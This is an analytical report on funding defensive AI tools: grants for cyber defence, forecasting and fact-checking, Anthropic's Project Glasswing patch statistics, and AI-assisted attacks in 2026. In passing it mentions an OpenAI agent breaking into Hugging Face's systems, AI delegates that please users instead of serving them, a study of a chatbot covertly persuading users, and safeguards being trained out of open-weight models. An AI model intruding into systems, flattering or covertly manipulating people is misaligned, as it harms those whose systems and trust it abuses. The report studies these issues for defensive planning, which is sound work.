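Computing power is another input. As AI takes over more research, progress in each field will depend more on how much computing power it receives, so Forethought suggests persuading company leaders and governments to reserve some for protective work. This may be the hardest of the four for outsiders to influence. OpenAI reportedly never delivered all the computing power it had promised its own Superalignment team.

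The last approach is to remove barriers that have little to do with AI. The negotiator might work well and still have no users because its interface is confusing or nobody trusts it with secrets. A funder could pay for better design or privacy technology, or help a foreign ministry prepare to adopt it. This work may need to start earliest, because better models don't make institutions change much faster. In Forethought's sketch of AI arbitration, for example, people have to trust the arbitrator before they agree to be bound by its decisions, and courts have to be willing to enforce those decisions.

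### What a few months are worth

A few months can decide whether a protection arrives before the danger, and can also make a large difference to how good the tool is. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months for task length, defenders who adopt new models six months late are using systems that can handle tasks only about a third as long as the newest ones can. At the seven-month doubling time that Buterin cited in 2025, their systems would handle tasks a little over half as long.

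Although faster progress makes each month gained worth more, it also shortens the useful life of a tool built around one model. Suppose a grant pays for scaffolding that doubles the length of the tasks a model can complete, and newer models then catch up without it. That lead would have lasted seven months at the older rate of progress, but lasts only 3.6 months at the newer one.

### The market, the next model and faster AI

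Targeted effort may make protective tools arrive sooner, because companies may take a year or two to respond to an opportunity and a funder can choose applications that the market neglects. A successful demonstration might also attract commercial investment. One objection is that companies will build anything worth having. Forethought accepts that they take many of the best opportunities, and that a grant may only replace work a company would have done anyway. AI might also make the work trivial to repeat a little later. Forethought therefore recommends work that AI will be slow to take over, such as collecting human judgements or running biological experiments.

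However, if companies neglect a tool because few people would pay for it, few people may use it even after a grant has paid for its development. The funder may then have to find users as well, and keep paying for longer than planned.

Another objection is that the next general model will make the work obsolete. This has happened before, when deep learning replaced earlier systems for machine translation. Forethought suggests aiming for gains in the near future, which is easier to predict, or investing in things that will still be useful with different models. A good dataset is more likely to stay useful than scaffolding written for one model. A short-lived tool can also produce data that helps train its successor.

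The remaining objection is that work on protective applications could speed up AI as a whole, leaving less time to prepare. Forethought thinks negotiation tools would have very little effect on this. They might add to the excitement that attracts investment, but they would also draw talented people away from other AI work. Forethought is less confident about automated research, because methods developed in one field may help automate others. In such cases, it would weigh the benefit of having the application earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if AI in general arrived later.

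Forethought doesn't estimate either side of that comparison. Carlsmith and the companies put automated alignment research first, and the objection is most serious there because the same system could also do capabilities research.

### Finding software flaws

Finding flaws in software is a good test of the market objection, because companies have clear reasons to pay for it. OpenAI started a $1 million grant programme for defensive uses of AI in 2023. According to Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, OpenAI refocused the programme on large-scale use of its own models in February 2026 and committed $10 million in API credits (prepaid access to those models). On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, a $1 billion commitment to subsidised cyber models, training and technical support for organisations that provide essential services.

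The sum grew a thousandfold in about three years. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI sets the price of the access it gives away, and $1 billion of access may cost it much less than that. But the trend suggests that an outside donor who spent $1 million on tools for finding software flaws in 2023 would have had little effect on when those tools arrived. General models became good at finding flaws largely because they became good at programming, which companies wanted for many other reasons. By July 2026, CISA was using one of these models to search federal code.

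Getting these tools to people who can't afford them is a separate problem. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the programme will begin with operators of essential services in the United States and later expand to other countries. Small utilities also need help acting on the flaws a model finds. The market pays generously for finding flaws but neglects this later step. A funder following Forethought's advice should therefore look for neglected steps as well as neglected applications.

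OpenAI also has commercial reasons for the programme, which introduces its products to new customers. It announced the funding less than two months after one of its own agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. These motives suggest that AI companies may fund cyber defence without much encouragement from philanthropists, though they don't make the help less useful to a hospital.

### Tools for reasoning and agreement

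Tools for negotiation, treaty verification and public reasoning have received far less money. Coefficient Giving, a large American grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, planned to spend $8–10 million on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. Its *Request for Proposals* gave a reason close to Forethought's. Coefficient Giving expected AI companies to fix blatant errors on their own, because customers dislike such errors, but to leave subtler errors and biases that don't hurt sales.

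Applications closed in February 2026. Later that month, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It said it would still assess the proposals it had received, but expected to support fewer projects than planned. Neglected fields often have only a few funders, so one funder's change of plan can prevent much of the expected speed-up.

The planned grants also show how difficult the obsolescence problem is, because a typical project would have lasted between six months and two years. At METR's current rate, the length of tasks that general models can complete would double almost seven times in two years, which is about a hundredfold increase. If general models catch up with superforecasters around the end of 2026, as ForecastBench's organisers expected, a two-year project to reach that standard might finish too late. Coefficient Giving also wanted tools that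 break a vague policy question into parts that people can forecast, or that explain a forecast to the person who has to use it. These seem less likely to become obsolete, because they would still be necessary with a more accurate forecaster.

Coefficient Giving responded to the concern about speeding up AI in general by saying that its grants were fairly small and went to particular uses rather than to basic improvements in models. This is reasonable, because ten million dollars is tiny compared with what companies spend on AI but can be a lot in a field with few other funders.

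The Future of Life Foundation, which ran the 2025 fellowship on AI for human reasoning, has made smaller awards. Its *Lab leaks, black holes and eggs* describes a 2026 competition for ways to build reliable knowledge bases with AI. Entrants had to help people work through three questions: where Covid came from, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are healthy. The Covid question is hard partly because experts can disagree so widely about the same evidence; six statistical analyses produced results that spanned 23 orders of magnitude. The foundation set aside about $200,000 and had awarded slightly more by 1 October. It hopes to use the resulting tools to guide its own spending.

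The Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* lists other small projects, including an app that encourages people to question their own arguments and a tool that turns arguments into interactive diagrams. Such prototypes have become easy to make. An organiser of the *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* told participants that they could paste a project description into a coding assistant, type "please continue" five times and have a working demonstration. The organiser said it was harder to tell whether a tool improves people's thinking.

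Treaty verification and high-stakes negotiation are much further from use. Forethought writes that the security they need isn't possible today, and that nobody yet knows how to make an AI delegate serve its user's real interests rather than just please them. Its suggested first projects include having AI delegates negotiate the temperature of an office. That would be useful practice, but a funder couldn't tell how much sooner it would lead to a working treaty verification tool.

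### The first AI fact-checks on X

The clearest example of a grant for public reasoning producing a working tool comes from Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users' ratings determine which notes X displays. Buterin included this kind of fact-checking among his defences for the information domain. In July 2025, X began letting people submit AI-written notes.

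A small team soon built an AI note writer and had one of its notes accepted. Its developer, who writes as nathanpmyoung, described the work in *World's First AI Community Note*. The system was mostly scaffolding around general models. One model searched the web, and another drafted a note, checked that the cited page supported the claim, and filtered out weak drafts. The developer called the system "mediocre", partly because, after reading only a few sources, it tended to claim that something hadn't happened. Even so, X users had seen its notes more than 700,000 times within three weeks.

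The Future of Life Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn paid for the work. nathanpmyoung wrote, "I doubt we'd have done this work without their funding." This is good evidence that the money changed what one team did, but weaker evidence that it changed when the technology arrived. The R Street Institute's *AI Note Writers Outperform Humans on X’s Community Notes Platform* describes a study of 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026, in which 24 AI accounts outperformed human contributors. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes that X displayed, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

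Somebody else would probably have built an AI note writer soon anyway, since so many other accounts followed within months. The grants may have saved a few weeks or months and encouraged others by showing that users would accept AI-written notes. X's decision to admit such notes probably mattered more than any grant, which supports Forethought's point about removing barriers. The eight leading accounts are anonymous, so outsiders can't easily tell whether philanthropy helped create any of them.

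### The OpenAI Foundation's larger sums

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has far more to spend. In March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion over the following year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). OpenAI listed several uses for the money, including medicine, AI resilience, community programmes and jobs. It counted some of the $1 billion towards an earlier commitment of $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience.

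The OpenAI Foundation uses "AI resilience" to mean helping society withstand AI's risks. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba reported that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for biological defence, cyber defence, model safety and research on young people. He wanted to help organisations that couldn't afford to prepare on their own. The essay didn't name the recipients, and in October the foundation was still promising on its home page to give more details of its work soon.

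The foundation has been more specific about biological data. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets that researchers can share. One project will collect data on how the body absorbs small molecules and run blind competitions to test whether AI can predict it. Mahajan and Trefethen argue that some datasets are valuable, but no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. These grants fit Forethought's advice well, since the market neglects the data, laboratory work is slow to automate, and future models can still use the results. But their main purpose is to find treatments, so they may do little to protect people from engineered diseases.

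Other programmes are more directly protective. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a project at the California Institute of Technology to detect dangerous proteins designed to look unlike known threats. In May, OpenAI offered vetted developers and American government partners wider access to GPT-Rosalind, its biology model, in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

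| Funder | Money | Purpose | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 billion in subsidised access and support, September 2026 | Cyber defence of essential services | Too early to tell |
| OpenAI Foundation | More than $130 million, 2026 | AI resilience | Few public details |
| OpenAI Foundation | More than $125 million, September 2026 | Public biological data | Data collection just beginning |
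| Coefficient Giving | $8–10 million planned, later reduced | Forecasting and reasoning tools | Unclear |
| Future of Life Foundation | Stipends of $25,000–50,000 each, 2025 | Reasoning and coordination tools | Several projects continued |
| Future of Life Foundation | More than $200,000 in prizes, 2026 | Knowledge bases built with AI | Winning entries announced |
| Future of Life Foundation and Jaan Tallinn | Amount not public, 2025 | AI note writer for X | Published notes within months |

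### How to measure a speed-up

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many months sooner any of these programmes produced a tool. A working tool doesn't show that a grant sped up its arrival, because it might have appeared at the same time without the grant. A funder could ask independent forecasters to predict when a tool will reach a certain standard with the grant and without it. The predictions would be uncertain, but they would at least prevent the funder from deciding afterwards that the money must have helped.

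It would be better to compare successful applicants with those who narrowly missed out. Coefficient Giving could have done this with its reduced budget by checking two years later which projects had working tools and real users. But this comparison would show only whether grants help particular teams. If an unfunded competitor releases an equally good tool a month later, the public gets such a tool only a month sooner because of the grant, however much the grant helped its recipient.

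The obsolescence objection is easier to test. Researchers could run each new general model with and without the scaffolding or training data that a grant paid for. Once the two versions perform equally well, the grant no longer provides an advantage. This test would be easy for forecasting tools, which already have benchmarks, but difficult for a treaty inspector that no state has used.

AI's effect on the speed of alignment research needs to be compared with its effect on capabilities research. If AI doubles the speed of safety research but triples that of capabilities research, alignment tools will arrive sooner than they otherwise would, but later relative to the systems they are meant to make safe. Chan and colleagues found little data on the effects of automation, and wrote that it was unclear whether safety teams gain as much productivity as others. They recommend that companies test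 AI systems on both kinds of research and survey their staff about how much AI speeds up each. Randomised trials would give better evidence but take more work. METR estimates that AI may be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic, but this covers AI progress as a whole, so it doesn't show whether safety research gains as much as capabilities research.

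## Whether defensive AI helps attackers as much as defenders

Getting a protective tool sooner is little use if it helps attackers just as much. Cybersecurity is the best domain for checking this because it is on nearly every list and has the most data. AI has also improved quickly there. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding software flaws, language models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

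Finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, so the models that Anthropic sells to everyone block most cyber work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). A patch is no use to attackers once everyone has installed it, but until then they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Whether flaw-finding AI favours defenders therefore depends largely on how long flaws stay unpatched.

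### The delay before repair

Suppose defenders find 100 flaws a week in widely used software and patch 20% of the open flaws each week. Attackers find the same flaws with their own AI and have a working attack 21 days after the defenders' discovery. By then, about 51 of each week's 100 flaws (0.8³) are still open, so attackers can use them. If better AI cuts the attackers' time to 7 days, they can use 80. Defenders would then have to patch half of the open flaws each week to bring that number down to 50.

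Finding more flaws makes it harder for maintainers to keep up with patching. In the example, they patch 20% of open flaws each week, so the list levels off at 500, when the 100 flaws patched each week equal the 100 newly found. If AI then triples discoveries to 300 a week, but maintainers can still patch only 100, the list grows by 200 every week.

Those extra flaws were already in the software, so finding them doesn't in itself make anyone less safe. The danger is that the list leaks or that attackers find the same flaws independently. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that such rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve. The company used to give maintainers 90 days before it published a flaw, assuming that nobody else was likely to find it in that time. For flaws it reports from January 2027, it will allow 30 days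 if they are serious and 45 if they are not, with more time for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure systems.

A shorter deadline puts pressure on maintainers and lets users take precautions, but it also exposes unpatched flaws to attackers. Anthropic is also shortening the wait between a patch's release and the publication of full technical details, from 45 days to 30. If the median repair takes 43 days, as in Verizon's figures, slightly more than half of repairs would be complete after 45 days, but fewer than half after 30.

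Some uses of AI avoid the delay. One is searching code for flaws before its release, which is the main reason Buterin is optimistic about software. Developers can also reduce a program's "attack surface", the parts that an outsider can reach, for instance by removing features that nobody needs. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's use of Claude for this on 25 open-source projects, and quotes security researcher Halvar Flake's view that it is "the one thing that reliably works". Machine-checked proofs rule out some flaws entirely. All three favour defenders more clearly than searching for flaws in software that millions of people already run.

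### Giving defenders the best models first

Defenders can also cope with the delay if they get a head start. "Differential access" means deciding who can use an AI model's hacking abilities, and when, so that defenders benefit more than attackers. It applies differential technology development to the users of a single technology. The choice among its three approaches depends mainly on how dangerous the abilities are.

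| Approach | Suited to | What the developer does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk abilities | Opens the model to everyone, or helps chosen defenders to adopt it | Attackers can use it too |
| Manage access | Medium-risk abilities | Checks who the users are, limits what each can do and watches for misuse | Complicated to run, and may slow adoption |
| Deny by default | The highest-risk abilities | Admits a few strictly vetted defenders | Most defenders go without |

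Even the strictest approach can help outsiders. For example, a government could keep a very capable model to itself and use it to test other organisations' defences.

The choice also depends on the defender. "Keystone defenders", such as the suppliers of very widely used software, are both important and able to handle a powerful model securely, so they are natural candidates for early access. "Low-maturity critical actors", such as a water utility with no security staff, matter just as much but lack the skills. They may need a finished product or someone to do the work for them. "Force multipliers", such as independent researchers who look for flaws in open-source code, are less critical themselves, but their work protects many others.

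The case for sharing even a dangerous model with defenders is that attackers will probably get something similar anyway. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The Singapore Consensus put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) explains that once a model's weights are public, people can run it on their own computers and train away its safeguards, so access controls and monitoring no longer work. Differential access therefore gives defenders a head start of some months, which they have to use for repairs. If they patched 20% of open flaws a week, a six-month head start would leave 0.3% of the original flaws open, while at 1% a week it would leave 77%.

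### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest public trial of the idea. IAPS, the think tank behind the 2025 expert survey, calls it a "differential access program" in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. The project started on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos to launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. About 150 more joined in June, from over 15 countries, including operators and suppliers in power, water and healthcare. Most participants are keystone defenders. For most of the June group, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on the organisation could affect more than 100 million people.

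In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three tiers of access, described in Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report. The lowest tier covers defensive work such as responding to break-ins, the middle one adds authorised test attacks, and the highest is for a small group testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Six months after Glasswing's launch, Anthropic has thus moved from a policy close to denying access by default towards managing access.

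According to Claims Journal, the partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. But there is no matching total for repairs. In one encouraging case, reported in Anthropic's May update *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can't count the repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products.

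Outsiders can follow the open-source flaws because Anthropic reports those to maintainers itself and publishes the totals. Coopersmith (2026) passed on the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) published the latest figures on 2 November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
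| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of reports without a patch has tripled, even though the share with one has doubled. Each week between the two dates, maintainers received about 150 reports and released about 23 patches. Roughly 3,000 reports were open on average, so maintainers patched less than 0.8% of them a week. At that rate, about 82% of today's open reports would still be open in six months.

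This calculation probably overstates the problem. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some are mistakes, and maintainers consider some real flaws not worth fixing. Other flaws may have been reported too recently to be patched, or may have a patch that Anthropic hasn't noticed. But even if half of the open reports needed no repair, about two thirds of the rest would still be open after six months. The table also leaves out the time users take to install a patch.

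Much of the delay comes before a maintainer hears of the flaw. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 flaws checked this way, partly because it lacks the capacity to report them faster. When Anthropic skips this check, maintainers have to do it themselves. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the example of curl, a data transfer tool that many other programs rely on. Curl's maintainers had assessed 25 of 34 published reports and accepted only six as flaws, all of low severity.

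VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, goes further and says the project "looks like a staggering failure". It counts only 15 additional fixes between 8 September and 2 November, against 11,813 new findings. Cornelißen shows that part of this criticism depends on the choice of figures. VulnCheck uses the 217 flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, whereas the total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix. Comparing fixes with all findings is also unfair to maintainers, who can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Cornelißen runs a smaller AI search, so he has an interest too. His team checks every flaw before reporting it, and says that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 it has reported. That suggests checking matters a lot, though nobody knows whether that rate could be sustained at Anthropic's scale.

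Who owns the code also affects how quickly flaws are patched. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic explains that these businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Partners now use Mythos to write patches too, but a person still has to review them because AI patches can be flawed, as described earlier.

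Some critics doubt that the head start was worth much. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic asks people to trust data it won't release in detail. If he is right, restricting Mythos kept little from attackers. Anthropic's own update cites some outside evidence that Mythos was ahead in carrying out attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. Both claims could be true, because a model can be much better at attacking and only slightly better at finding flaws.

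VulnCheck also reports that attackers have used only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be so, but the number would also be low if defenders had patched the flaws before attackers could use them. The count leaves out flaws that Anthropic hasn't published.

The trial shows that early access lets defenders find flaws far faster than before. For open-source software, it hasn't shown that they can repair those flaws before attackers catch up. Anthropic accepts much of this, and when it launched a wider "Cyber Mission" in October, it wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026). The mission offers open-source projects proposed patches as well as free scans, and sends engineers to operators of critical infrastructure, who are often the defenders least able to use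 a model on their own. Governments have approached the same problem with clearinghouses and patching deadlines.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not new in kind. It thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

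Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). The daily rate rose nearly eightfold, from under 7 to about 52. Many of the breaches may have involved AI.

These figures are good evidence that attacks have increased, but much weaker evidence about the offence-defence balance. The Japanese figure counts reports, and one break-in at a company that stores data for hundreds of clients could lead to hundreds of reports. Organisations may also have become better at noticing intruders. It is often hard to tell whether an attacker used AI.

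Neither source counts the attacks that defenders stopped. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month and 2% succeed, which gives 20 victims. If AI lets them make 8,000 attempts and better defences cut the success rate to 1%, there are 80 victims. Someone who looked only at the number of breaches would conclude that defences had got worse, even though each attempt is half as likely to succeed. The balance also depends on what each side spends. The NCSC says attacks have become cheaper, but nobody has published a comparable figure for the cost of defence.

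The NCSC's view that ordinary precautions would prevent nearly all of these attacks is more informative than the totals. If that is right, few of the attackers can have needed the hidden flaws that Glasswing's partners look for. The rise is therefore weak evidence that Glasswing has failed, and a more successful Glasswing would probably have prevented few of the attacks. Tighter control of the best models wouldn't have helped much either, because attackers managed with open models and resold access.

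Many victims probably lacked the basic protections that Anthropic recommended in May alongside faster patching, such as a second check at login, safer default settings and detailed logs. AI can help set these up, but somebody has to be responsible for them. So AI seems so far to have helped attackers most against organisations that neglect the basics. It could have helped well-run organisations more than their attackers, but these figures wouldn't show it.

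The NCSC can judge only the attacks it knows about. Skilled intruders who use an unknown flaw are the least likely to appear in its figures, and good practice helps least against them. Better evidence would include the share of attempted attacks that succeed against well-defended organisations and the number of days between the discovery of a flaw and its first use. The quarterly breach trends that CSIS has proposed might supply some of this evidence.

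### Biology and persuasion

Repair takes much longer in biology than in software, because a vaccine can't be downloaded like a patch. But attackers are slowed too, since making a pathogen takes practical skill as well as information. In a randomised trial with 153 novices in a laboratory, Hong and colleagues found that help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The trial doesn't cover trained biologists or the much stronger models of late 2026. Its result suggests that laboratory work slowed would-be attackers in biology, much as patching slows defenders in software, and that defenders could lose this advantage as AI gets better at teaching or automating such work.

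Persuasion has no equivalent of a software patch, and people often disagree about who the attacker is. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. If the result holds for other subjects, hidden persuasion is much weaker than open persuasion, though it is the hardest kind to guard against. A health service correcting a rumour and the people who started it can both use open persuasion, which works equally well for anyone who can get people to talk to a chatbot.
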